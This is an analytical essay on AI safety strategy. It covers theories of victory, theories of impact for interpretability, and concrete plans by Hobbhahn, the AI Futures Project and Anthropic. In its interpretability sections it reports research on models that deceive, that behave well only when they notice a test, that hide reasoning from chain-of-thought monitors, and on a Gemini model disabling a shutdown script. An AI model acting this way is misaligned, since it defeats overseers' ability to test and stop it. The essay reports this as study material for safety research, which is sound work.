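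The announcement of the survey contains no results. Räuker and Aird put a summary in an online folder and let people in on request. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because it had reached the maximum number of individual readers, but still asks them to follow its policy on sharing the contents. The most useful part in open circulation is a list of five types of theory of victory, which Convergence Analysis reproduces in its guide:

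- An international regime monitors AI and prevents unsafe development.
- The United States, probably with its allies, uses its influence to prevent unsafe development.
- Leading AI companies give safety a higher priority, coordinate with one another and push for measures that reduce risk.
- A single company builds a minimal AI system that is safely under control, and uses it to end the most dangerous period.
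- Humanity tries many ways of reducing risk, keeps its institutions competent and adaptable, and "muddles through".

Most of these are incomplete theories of victory by Katzke and Bullock's criteria, because they describe how to reach an end state but barely describe the end state itself. If one company ends the dangerous period, it is unclear who governs afterwards. If the companies coordinate, it is unclear what would keep a newcomer from refusing to coordinate ten years later. Muddling through prescribes very little, and Forethought rejects it outright, arguing that the change will be too fast and too large.

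Neither list is complete. The list of five has no separate entry for defensive acceleration, and Katzke and Bullock's list of three omits self-restraint by companies. The survey is also dated, because it came just before the release of ChatGPT changed what governments were willing to consider.

More recent writing has the opposite fault. Most of the hopeful visions in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describe where the world ends up but skip the transition, when AI is improving quickly, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished and nobody has yet secured power. The essay describes this period as the most useful part to work on. People who start from the end state may therefore describe it in detail and stop there. Katzke and Bullock guard against this by requiring a strategy as well.

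Newcomers to the field now study several possible answers to the question. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a unit in an online course, begins with a strategy for people who do not know which scenario they are in. It then covers the nine visions that Delaney and colleagues mapped, and lists Katzke and Bullock's essay as optional reading.

### The objection that AI has no past wars

One reader told Katzke and Bullock that the whole approach would fail because military theories of victory come from studying what went wrong in earlier wars, and there are no earlier transitions to advanced AI to study. The reader also criticized one of their historical examples, Bertrand Russell's 1945 proposal that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to make other countries disarm. Soviet spies helped end that monopoly. The discussion that followed addressed the spies but not the lack of earlier transitions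 to learn from.

During the Cold War, Colin Gray's *Nuclear strategy: the case for a theory of victory* (1979) dealt with a war between nuclear powers, which nobody had ever fought. Gray warned that if deterrence failed, an American president would have to surrender or go ahead without a clear strategy. According to *Strategy in the New Era of Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (Becker, 2020), Gray thought that a threat of mutual suicide was hard to believe. He also thought that without a public strategy, civilian officials could not sensibly decide which weapons the country needed. Funders of AI safety are in a similar position when they have to compare projects without an agreed aim.

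Gray's example shows that strategists can ask for a theory of victory without past cases, but not that they can produce a good one. Robert Jervis, one of Gray's best-known critics, replied that the real problem was that victory in a nuclear war was impractical. The same could be true of AI if no achievable end state meets all five criteria. To find out, people would still have to write out the candidate end states and look for flaws in them.

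Military strategists also get less practice than the objection assumes. Hoffman treats every strategy as an untested hypothesis, and quotes another analyst's remark that in war there is little or no chance to test a strategy before lives are at stake. That is a reason to state the theory openly, so others can at least check its logic and compare it with history. Roberts also recommends war games and "red-teaming", in which a separate group attacks the plan, and wants people from outside the military to take part. AI strategists can already state their theories openly and run such exercises with outsiders.

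The objection still has some force, because a general can study hundreds of wars that partly resemble the next one, while AI strategists have to borrow from other subjects. Katzke and Bullock mainly compare AI to nuclear weapons, and they admit that the comparison is imperfect because AI has many profitable uses and thieves can copy a finished model. The nuclear record is also discouraging. Einstein called for a world government. Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in cooperating with the Soviet Union to avoid an arms race, but the effort failed after a bad meeting with Churchill. Like Russell, these men had an end state in mind, but none of their proposals was adopted. A clear aim is therefore at most one of several things that success requires.

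### Backchaining instead of surveys

The alignment researcher John Wentworth agrees that it would be valuable to know which intermediate goals are worth pursuing, but thinks a survey is the wrong way to find out. He would start from an end goal such as "don't die to AI" and backchain, or reason backwards to the present. Other people would criticize the results, and researchers would gather information about which options exist. The aim would be to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of. He considers surveys useful for a separate task, letting people know what others think.

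Wentworth's criticism of Rethink Priorities' survey method supports the case for starting from the end state. A vote on 53 goals can show which ones are popular, but not whether the voters have good reasons. In the survey's defence, Räuker and Aird also asked for theories of victory and for goals missing from their list. They said they hoped, among other things, to guide later research, and they did not present the ratings as a substitute for it.

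But Wentworth's own starting point, "Don't die to AI", is only an outcome to avoid, and very different worlds satisfy it, including one with a permanent moratorium and one with a leviathan. The step just before success is different in each, so we can't reason back very far without picking a more definite end state.

Defensive acceleration has a more definite end state, in which defending against AI-enabled attacks is reliably easier than carrying them out. To reach it, developers must build protective technologies before dangerous ones spread. That requires governments to fund the protective technologies and hold back the dangerous ones, so officials must be able to tell them apart in advance. Katzke and Bullock observe that this is sometimes impossible. Working backward from the end state thus reveals an obstacle and a research question that a poll on funding for defensive technology could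 easily miss.

Each step in backchaining is a judgement, and a person working alone may not notice a bad one. Surveys can help with this. Muehlhauser spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement, even on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. Wentworth doubts that most people who work on strategy full-time produce more of value than those who write about it in their spare time. A better survey might ask respondents to write out their steps and mark the one they trust least, so that researchers could see where the disagreements begin.

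## Theory of impact: how a research agenda is meant to reduce risk

Researchers have to choose what to study before the field agrees on an end state. A theory of impact lets them leave open how the whole transition to advanced AI succeeds, which makes sense when a finding would be useful in several scenarios. For example, a reliable test for deception in AI models would help a company decide whether to release a model and would also help inspectors under an international moratorium, so the team developing the test doesn't need to predict which of them will use it.

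People in the field use "theory of impact" in two senses. In 2020, Dafoe used it to mean a general account of how AI governance research does good. Other writers use it to mean one specific mechanism, so a single agenda can have twenty theories of impact.

### Assets and decisions

In Dafoe's two-stage asset-decision model, research builds up assets that later help someone, such as an AI researcher, chief executive, general or head of state, make an important decision well. The assets include a shared sense of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections those advisers need to be heard, as well as technical solutions and strategic insights.

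An example with invented numbers shows how the stages combine. Suppose a team studies how states could verify a treaty on AI. There is a 10 per cent chance that serious negotiations ever happen, and a 30 per cent chance that the negotiators would then use the team's work. If they do, a good treaty becomes 5 percentage points more likely. The research therefore raises the chance of a good treaty by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.15 percentage points. In practice, any of the three factors can be zero. For example, even excellent research has no effect if the negotiators have never heard of it.

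The team can do this calculation without a theory of victory, but it has to know which decisions matter, and that depends on where the danger comes from. Dafoe describes three perspectives. If the main danger is a single system far more capable than people, the most important decisions belong to the few groups likely to build it. If the main danger is an "ecology" of AI systems that together outperform people, many more decisions matter, including those of ordinary policymakers. The same is true if the main danger is AI as a general-purpose technology that upsets nuclear deterrence and the economy as it spreads. Dafoe gives weight to all three perspectives and so recommends a broad portfolio of research.

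Dafoe also uses the model to criticise a common view of research, the "product model", in which a grant is valuable mainly because it pays for written answers to specific questions. This view suits research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows in advance what product they want. Dafoe thinks it survives in other fields partly because researchers have to promise funders something concrete and their careers depend on publications.

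In the alternative, the "field-building model", most of the value of research comes from its effects on researchers and their field. Researchers become more competent, gain authority, and find and train junior colleagues. Dafoe estimates that assets other than the written product provide perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research. He puts the written product's share higher in technical AI safety, but still below half.

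Dafoe doubts that any plan written many years in advance would survive, and his main example is the failed attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H.G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee a dangerous arms race. But the negotiations depended on details that nobody could have known that early, such as the quarrels over Eastern Europe and Truman's and Stalin's characters. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that the field needs trusted experts who can adapt. The example doesn't entirely support him, though, because Wells helped by writing something decades in advance.

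### What could test the 80 per cent

Dafoe gives no data for the estimate. He led a research centre at the time, and people who lead centres that train researchers have a reason to favour the field-building model, just as authors have a reason to favour the product model.

Nobody can measure how much risk a piece of research removed, so a test of the estimate would have to examine influence on decisions. An evaluator could pick fifty past decisions about AI, such as clauses in a law or a company's safety policy, and ask the people who made them whether the idea came from a document, an adviser who had done the research, or neither. If advisers accounted for about four-fifths of the traceable influence, the estimate would look reasonable. However, people remember whom they met better than what they read, so interviews would probably overstate the advisers' influence.

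Comparing research fellows with applicants who narrowly missed the fellowship would help show whether the fellows would have become trusted advisers anyway. If so, the research contributed less to their becoming advisers.

Even perfect data might not produce a single percentage for how much of the impact comes from research products rather than people, because the impact often depends on both. Suppose a ministry invites a researcher to advise it because of her paper on chip exports, and her advice draws on what she learned while writing it. She would not have been invited without the paper, and the ministry would have misread the paper without her. Removing either would destroy most of the value, so each could be credited with well over half.

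A more practical question for a funder is whether the next $100,000 would do more good paying an established expert to write a report or a newcomer to learn the subject. The answer will change over time. Dafoe expects the product model to fit better as a problem becomes urgent and someone needs an actual text, such as the constitution of a new institution. Legislators in Britain and the United States now have bills on superintelligence before them, so written answers are probably more useful than they were in 2020.

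The exact figure matters little. Dafoe still advises researchers to concentrate on good research products, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify the spending by the skills and businesses that result. A funder who follows this advice gets some of both kinds of asset.

### Twenty mechanisms for one agenda

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is the clearest example of the other sense of the term. Developers train a modern model, a network of billions of numbers, on data instead of writing its rules by hand, and nobody can tell from looking at the numbers why the model gives a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps of the computation that produces the answer.

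Neel Nanda was doing this work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, when he collected the arguments he had heard for why it would reduce existential risk. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, promised 19 of them, and the list as it now stands has 20. They fall into six groups:

| Mechanism | Entries on Nanda's list | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
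| Checking models | Audit a finished model; detect deception; audit a training run; catch problems early in training | Developers, who withhold or retrain a model |
| Training better models | Reward the right reasons as well as the right answers; check each step when AI systems help to train others; build the tools into training; favour models whose behaviour has a short explanation | Developers, who change their methods |
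| Learning about AI | Speed up other safety research; predict future systems; foresee sudden jumps in ability; test theories about how AI could go wrong | Safety researchers, and anyone who relies on their findings |
| Changing institutions | Help developers trust each other; create a norm of inspection; make regulation possible; shift research culture in two ways | Companies, regulators and other AI researchers |
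| Using AI differently | Learn from a model's internals instead of deploying it; have trusted AI systems inspect stronger ones | Developers |
| None given | Surely it helps to understand black boxes | Nobody in particular |

A small discussion group rated the entries out of ten. Speeding up other safety research came first, followed by detecting deception and auditing finished models. Regulation and trust between developers came last. Nanda warned readers not to take these snap judgements seriously.

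He wrote the post in one to three hours and was still pleased with it when he reviewed it later. By then he was unsure how often researchers should think about theories of impact at all, but he preferred keeping several in mind to reasoning backwards from a single fragile one. Keeping several is a sensible way to guard against one mechanism failing, though even a long list may not contain a complete path to lower risk.

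### From a finding to a lower risk

Detecting deception is the mechanism that people most often give as the reason for doing interpretability. The worry is that a model might behave well in tests only because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released. A test of its behaviour would then reveal little, whereas its internal activity might give it away. For this to reduce risk, several things have to happen:

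1. Researchers find an internal sign that appears when a model is deceiving people and not otherwise.
2. The sign still works on newer and more capable models.
3. Developers look for it before they release a model.
4. When they find it, they withhold the model and remove the deception itself, rather than just the sign.
5. No competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are deceptive. The test catches 8 of them and also wrongly flags 5 of the 90 honest models. If developers withhold every flagged model, they release 87, of which 2 are deceptive, so the share of deceptive models on the market falls from 10 per cent to just over 2 per cent. If commercial pressure makes them release half of the flagged models anyway, 6 deceptive models get out. Even if the test caught all 10, releasing half of them would still put 5 deceptive models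 on the market.

The final two steps are also shaky. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) quotes objections from two other researchers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that if a careful company finds a dangerous model and holds it back, a less careful one may build the same thing and release it. Charlie Steiner added that a company that retrains a model without understanding what went wrong will probably get the same result.

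Nanda's discussion group disagreed about whether developers should also use such a test during training, and penalise models that fail it. Nanda feared that this would break the test, because training would reward any model that learned to hide the sign. He preferred to save the test for finished models, which would not have been trained against it. Others replied that a finished model might deceive well enough to fool the test, but would first have to pass through a stage of deceiving clumsily, which the test could catch and training could correct. The disagreement matters for step 4, because a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes is in effect training against the test.

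A quite different mechanism on the list uses interpretability to bring about a slowdown. Researchers find a model that seems safe but is in fact deceptive, other teams confirm the finding, and company heads and officials are alarmed enough to agree to slow down. Safety researchers then use the extra time well. The method doesn't need to work on every model, because one clear case might be enough. But the political steps are much harder than the scientific ones, and the finding has to persuade people who would not have been persuaded by the model's behaviour alone.

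Segerie doubts that it would. AI systems already bluff at poker, and he doesn't know what further demonstration would impress people without technical training. But a poker program that bluffs is doing what it was built to do. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), gives a more useful example, in which an AI model puts a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model may have been confused, and people are unlikely to respond properly until someone can show what happened and why, which interpretability could help to do.

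### Segerie's case against the list

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches courses on AI safety, went through Nanda's list entry by entry and rejected nearly all of it. His most general objection is that other methods usually work better than interpretability. Regulators and companies can already test how models behave. In one survey of expert opinion on good practice at AI companies, none of the 50 recommendations mentioned interpretability. People have bypassed chatbots' safeguards without examining the models' internals, and Segerie expected that anyone who discovered deception in a leading model would do so with ordinary prompts.

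Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered in the comments that detecting deception by other means is even harder. One popular alternative, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers (its "chain of thought"), can fail because a deceptive model need not include its real reasons. Training the model not to write deceptive thoughts might only teach it to hide them. Hubinger also thought that good safety tests would probably need interpretability.

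Segerie next argues that nobody is close to detecting deception by examining a model's internals. Hubinger himself had described eight levels of progress in interpretability, only the top two of which would help against deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. Such an examination may also find nothing, because a model that has never had the chance to seize power need not be planning to, just as a factory robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

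Some defenders largely agreed with him on this point. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, estimated that an adequate explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He said researchers would also need to explain almost any part picked at random, but they had mostly chosen easy parts and explained even those poorly. Greenblatt had more hope for methods that start with a model's overall behaviour and work downwards.

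It is also unclear what success would look like. One idea, "enumerative safety", is to list all of a model's "features", the concepts it represents internally, and look for dangerous ones. Segerie replies that a feature for recognising guns doesn't make a model dangerous, and that dangerous abilities, such as hacking, arise from combinations of many harmless features. One commenter accepted this but pointed out that the objection applies to only one use of interpretability. Segerie also argues against relying on interpretability for prediction. Researchers had explained several surprising behaviours after others noticed them, but he knew of none that they had foreseen. This argument is also limited, because it is based on what the tools had done by 2023 and is weaker evidence about what better tools might do.

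Segerie feared that interpretability might even cause harm, because a better understanding of models could help companies build more powerful ones and partial results could make people feel too safe. He later decided he had probably been wrong about it helping companies. A theory of impact should still account for such harms, but Nanda's list contains only benefits.

Another complaint was that too many people were working on interpretability. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on the topic. An organiser said the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering, and that interpretability had drawn him away from finance, not from other safety research. If many newcomers are like him, moving them to better topics would be harder than Segerie assumes.

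Finally, Segerie argued that even complete success would leave many dangers in place. Physicists understand nuclear weapons thoroughly, but the weapons still threaten everyone. Shah replied that this objection applies to most technical AI safety work, so Segerie should have criticized all of it or none. Segerie more or less accepted this and said he thought governance work deserved a larger share of the funding.

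The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the most fundamental reply. He thought Segerie was reasoning about new science in the wrong way, since Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical uses, and nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research. The lack of a visible use is weak evidence against a young science, but someone still has to decide how many people should work on it. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers had chosen interpretability.

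Shah took a position between the two. He described his company's interpretability work as a bet on creating new "affordances", meaning things safety researchers can't do now but will be able to do. For example, two AI systems in a debate might be able to challenge each other's internal reasoning as well as stated arguments. He didn't try to trace each project to a final use, but he wanted researchers to practise on real tasks, because they fail at such tasks if they haven't understood the model.

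Segerie's favourite theory of impact was outreach, since interpretability fascinates students and brings talented people into the field. This benefit doesn't depend on the science succeeding, and it is the kind of asset that Dafoe's field-building model emphasises. *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability*, a later reply, sets a fair standard for critics, who must show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference in the great majority of possible futures but needn't prove that it can never help. Segerie's arguments come closest to meeting this standard for the mechanisms that require a complete understanding of a model.

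### The turn away from complete understanding

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he proposed something like an MRI scan for AI. Developers would scan a model for a wide range of problems, try to fix them with further training, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

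Amodei's optimism rested on recent results. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to translate the model's tangled internal activity into separate features. Its researchers had also begun to trace how features work together. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model first activates "Texas" and then "Austin". But Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, which would mean that Anthropic had found only about 3 per cent of them. He also acknowledged a gap between the theory and its practical value.

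In one attempt to close the gap, a "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is better evidence than finding another million features would be, because it tests whether the tools help people find faults in a model. Amodei doesn't say how the successful teams would have done without the tools.

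Nanda, who by then led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was moving the other way. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he expected no current line of research to produce a highly reliable check on superintelligent systems, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but he points out that it is extremely hard to show there is none, because they may have missed it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July, reported that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead".

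In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under the procedure it describes, researchers start with an account of how their work could help advanced AI go well. They then derive a "North Star", an intermediate goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Since those models don't exist yet, they pick a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

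The team had learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured its progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity. The scores rose, but nobody could say what a given score was good for. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected autoencoders to help build detectors that worked better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. They were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal other researchers had hidden in a model, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

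The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's existing tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers recorded its internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and took the difference between them. When they subtracted this "steering vector" from the model's activity, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time.

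Interpretability researchers repaired a safety test on a leading model before its release, which is the first half of a theory of impact. The second half is that someone makes a different decision as a result, and Google DeepMind's account doesn't report that anyone did so because of the 8 per cent. The example also only partly supports the team's procedure of working back from a North Star. According to Google DeepMind, the project began instead when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use.

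Ngo raised the same weakness in general terms. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that theories of change lead researchers away from important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only ideas that would be useful within ten years. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risk from AI substantially. The team's procedure does leave some room for curiosity. Researchers may explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then have to find a task that shows they have learned something real. Two weeks is short for work like Darwin's, but most projects are more modest, and a deadline stops them from dragging on.

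Interpretability work can teach people how a model thinks, or it can improve a practical measure such as the rate of deception, but achieving one doesn't always achieve the other. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers who try to do both at once may end up caring only about the measure. Anthropic's steering vector shows how that could happen, since it worked even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on in the model.

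*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the new approach.

### Which mechanisms gained evidence

These results support some of Nanda's original mechanisms much better than others. Google DeepMind describes two other relevant projects. In one, researchers blocked unwanted concepts inside a model during training, which kept it from picking up bad behaviour from its training data. In the other, they investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the model which one did, it always complied. As Segerie would have predicted, they did not need to look inside the model.

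| Mechanism | Change since 2022 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a model is free of deception | Lost ground | Complete understanding still looks far off, and a search can always miss something |
| Finding particular faults in a model | Gained most | Blue teams found a planted fault, and Anthropic repaired a misleading test |
| Improving training | Gained a little | Blocking unwanted concepts worked, but only in experiments |
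| Testing theories about how AI could go wrong | Gained, with doubts | Researchers can now study real misbehaviour, but often need only simple methods |
| Predicting future systems | Little change | Researchers still mostly explain what others have already noticed |
| Creating a norm of inspection | Gained a little | Anthropic looked inside a model as part of an audit before release |
| Making regulation possible | Little change | Amodei thought it too early to require scans, as nobody knows what a law should ask for |
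| Helping developers trust each other | No evidence | In none of these cases did one developer inspect another's model |
| Learning from models instead of deploying them | Lost ground as a safety measure | Amodei reports progress in understanding models of DNA and proteins, but companies deploy their models anyway |

Amodei's goal for 2027 would properly test the mechanism that gained most, if someone first defines "most model problems". For example, red teams could plant fifty different faults in a set of models, and some blue teams could look for them with interpretability tools while others used only prompts and the chain of thought. If the teams with the tools found 45 faults and the others found 20, the tools would have proved useful. If both found 45, Segerie would have been right that there are easier ways to find faults.

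## Concrete plans: actors, steps and dates

Finding 45 of 50 faults in a model improves safety only if a developer then has to fix them before releasing it. A theory of impact can leave open which developer must do this and when, but a plan has to specify both. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that AI models had become so capable that continuing without a clear plan was irresponsible. He was worried that so few detailed plans were public.

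The argument for plans is that people can carry them out and others can check whether they have. Nobody can carry out a theory of victory, because much of it describes what rival governments and companies will do. The statement "AI companies should slow down together" assigns no duty to anyone in particular, so nobody can breach it. If a plan says "this company will not use a new model for its own research until 14 days after training it", an employee could report a breach on day three.

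A plan also has to name actors who can agree or refuse to carry it out. A theory of change may rely on "policymakers", but a plan has to name a specific office, so that anyone can ask its head whether it will do its part. The plan also needs a budget, so that the people paying know what they are agreeing to, and instructions for what to do if a step fails.

Evaluators also check theories of change, link by link, but people can check a plan earlier and more easily. In the imaginary fellowship for model testers, the staff need a year to learn whether employers hired the graduates, whereas a funder could notice in the first month that there were no instructors. The funder would then learn whether the staff were keeping their promises, but not whether employers need more testers.

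### The plan of 2024

An AI safety researcher looked back at one plan in *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts that appeared in April on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's debate takes place. As the author understood it in mid-2024, the plan for "victory" had three steps:

1. Buy time. AI companies would promise in advance to stop if tests showed that their models had become too dangerous, and governments would set limits that no developer could cross. A less popular option was for a careful company to get so far ahead that it could spend many months on safety.
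2. Get useful research out of AI systems. Developers would build models good enough to double or triple researchers' productivity, and keep them in check with whatever methods worked, even if those methods would fail on much stronger models.
3. Turn that research into technical and political solutions before the time ran out.

The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to "wing it".

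The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for promises to pause once the danger was obvious. It also assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve the technical problems without help from AI, that fairly weak AI systems could provide that help, and that researchers could state the problems precisely enough for such systems to work on them.

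The author thinks the community largely followed the plan. It put a lot of effort into Anthropic, which was supposed to do safety research, pioneer the voluntary promises and give safety-minded people a say in decisions. Others worked on tests for dangerous abilities, methods for controlling current models, and longer-term research that AI systems might one day take over from humans.

This judgement concerns activities, and an evaluator would also ask about outcomes. The first step was meant to gain time, but the plan gained little. *Have we already lost?* describes what happened to the promises companies made in documents called responsible scaling policies. Its author helped write the blog post that set out the original vision, in which companies would stop scaling up their models whenever tests revealed a serious danger. Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted looser versions, and many companies'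 policies never mention withdrawing a model. Elon Musk's xAI has plausibly broken its own policy already, and even Anthropic has made its policy substantially less strict.

Meanwhile, the research group METR found in 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing exponentially, and the trend continued or even sped up over the following year. The author could no longer rule out the almost complete automation of programming by 2028, so there might be less time to act. The more ambitious research agendas, including mechanistic interpretability, had not produced major results. The Trump administration opposed "AI safety" by name, reversed several measures that had looked promising, and antagonised the allies whom any international agreement would need.

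The author also thinks that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, adjusted for skill, whereas in 2024 it had only the largest share. The author gives no figures, but concludes that the community doesn't really exist independently of the company. One commenter called this an exaggeration, because there are many other AI safety organisations. Another wondered whether the author meant that organisations without close ties to Anthropic have little influence. Someone replied that this was plausible for technical work but false in governance, policy and public opinion. Whatever Anthropic's exact share, the plan had no substitute for Anthropic if the company turned out to be wrong about an important question, or if profit distorted its judgement.

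The second step went better. The third post, *Have we already lost?*, answers no, partly because improvised methods for keeping models in check had worked on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly, and their written reasoning was still fairly honest. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power. In 2024 many people had thought that unlikely and so doubted any strategy that required a careful company to be in the lead.

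One commenter objected that this had been "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and not the plan of the whole field. The organisation that runs LessWrong, for example, had put much of its effort into ensuring people could pursue other plans. PauseAI and ControlAI reject the plan's first assumption, that nobody could halt development soon. The author's claim that "the community" carried out the plan is therefore true of at most one influential part of the field.

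The series also reconstructs the plan after the fact. Hobbhahn's complaint in January 2025 suggests that few people had published such a plan, and without a dated document from the time, nobody can tell whether the author has improved this one in hindsight. The author admits to having been naive, which counts against a flattering retelling. The plan names one company, gives no dates, and has a single fallback that its own supporters disliked, so it is closer to a theory of victory that lacks its final stage.

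### Two plans with more detail

Hobbhahn began by imagining that an AI company asks him for a plan. The company believes it will build artificial general intelligence by 2027, and it promises to do whatever he proposes as long as the plan doesn't delay the company by more than three months.

His answer includes a timeline in which AI would reliably complete eight-hour research-engineering tasks in 2026 and be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. By then, the company must have achieved at least two things: its models must be secure against theft, and the first AI system that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully deceiving the people who use it. The plan is deliberately pessimistic and assumes no scientific breakthroughs, no treaty and no major new laws in the United States or Britain.

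Hobbhahn considers the first of the two layers of measures essential and the second important but less urgent. In the first layer, which of two defences the company should mainly rely on depends on whether models keep reasoning in a form that people can read and trust. The other defence serves as a backup. The dates look about right so far. In November 2026, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expected AI to automate and accelerate a large part of AI research during 2027.

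The plan includes costs, which let its author find a contradiction in it. He asks companies to accept models that cost twice as much to run in ordinary use, and up to five times as much where the stakes are high, if that keeps the models' reasoning readable. But he admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also be unwilling to pay for this. He lists other flaws, such as the lack of a clear estimate of how much risk the company should accept.

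A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* objected that the plan assumes governments will stay out, and sketched an alternative in which the United States oversees AI development closely and curbs the race. The objection is mostly fair, though Hobbhahn does expect the American government and military to protect the leading project from spies and attackers. He has the state guard the company without any say over what the company does, which seems unlikely.

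The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes more political will in its proposal, released in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the proposal as a road map rather than another of the group's predictions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, summarised the sequence in December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland (2026) writes that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The two countries should then negotiate a slowdown. Plan B begins only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. Under it, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

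Plan B is a real fallback, but the condition for switching to it is vague. Somebody has to decide when the talks have failed, and American companies eager to resume will have a stake in that decision. The order of the steps is also unsettled. In the original scenario, the international deal comes before serious American regulation, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggested that it might be better to start with American regulation.

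| | The 2024 plan | Hobbhahn | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | AI companies, above all Anthropic, and safety researchers | The leading AI company | The United States, then China as well |
| When | No dates | Before AI can replace a top researcher, which he expects in 2027 | A pause as soon as possible, then talks |
| Political will it assumes | Enough for promises to pause later | Enough for a three-month delay | Enough for a pause now and an international deal |
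| If a step fails | Try to win the race by many months | A second line of defence, but nothing if the company won't pay | Plan B, once the talks have failed |

Backups can make a plan much more likely to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each condition had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. If each also had an equally reliable, independent backup, a condition and its backup would both fail only 1 per cent of the time, and the plan would succeed about 92 per cent of the time.

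In practice, backups are seldom independent. For example, a government too distracted to negotiate a treaty may also be too distracted to regulate its own companies. Hobbhahn recognised this problem and wanted a better version of his plan to have defences that fail for different reasons. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends writing plans that cover several scenarios, then choosing the path that needs the fewest conditions. Its best example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compare four futures and prefer one in which governments build the means to switch off AI development and then halt it. Counting conditions is a crude way to choose, though, because a plan that needs one very unlikely condition can be less likely to succeed than a plan that needs five likely ones.

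### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can carry out a smaller plan without waiting for anyone else. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down to give work on preventing risks time to keep up. He returned to the subject on 30 November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses "theory of change" and "plan" for different things. His "theory of change" is the reason for founding Anthropic. He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can lead others to do the same, because they will copy its published safety methods and compete for staff who care about responsible practice. His "three-step plan" is the proposal from September. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United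 States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, and it has begun working with such evaluators.

The new essay also revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

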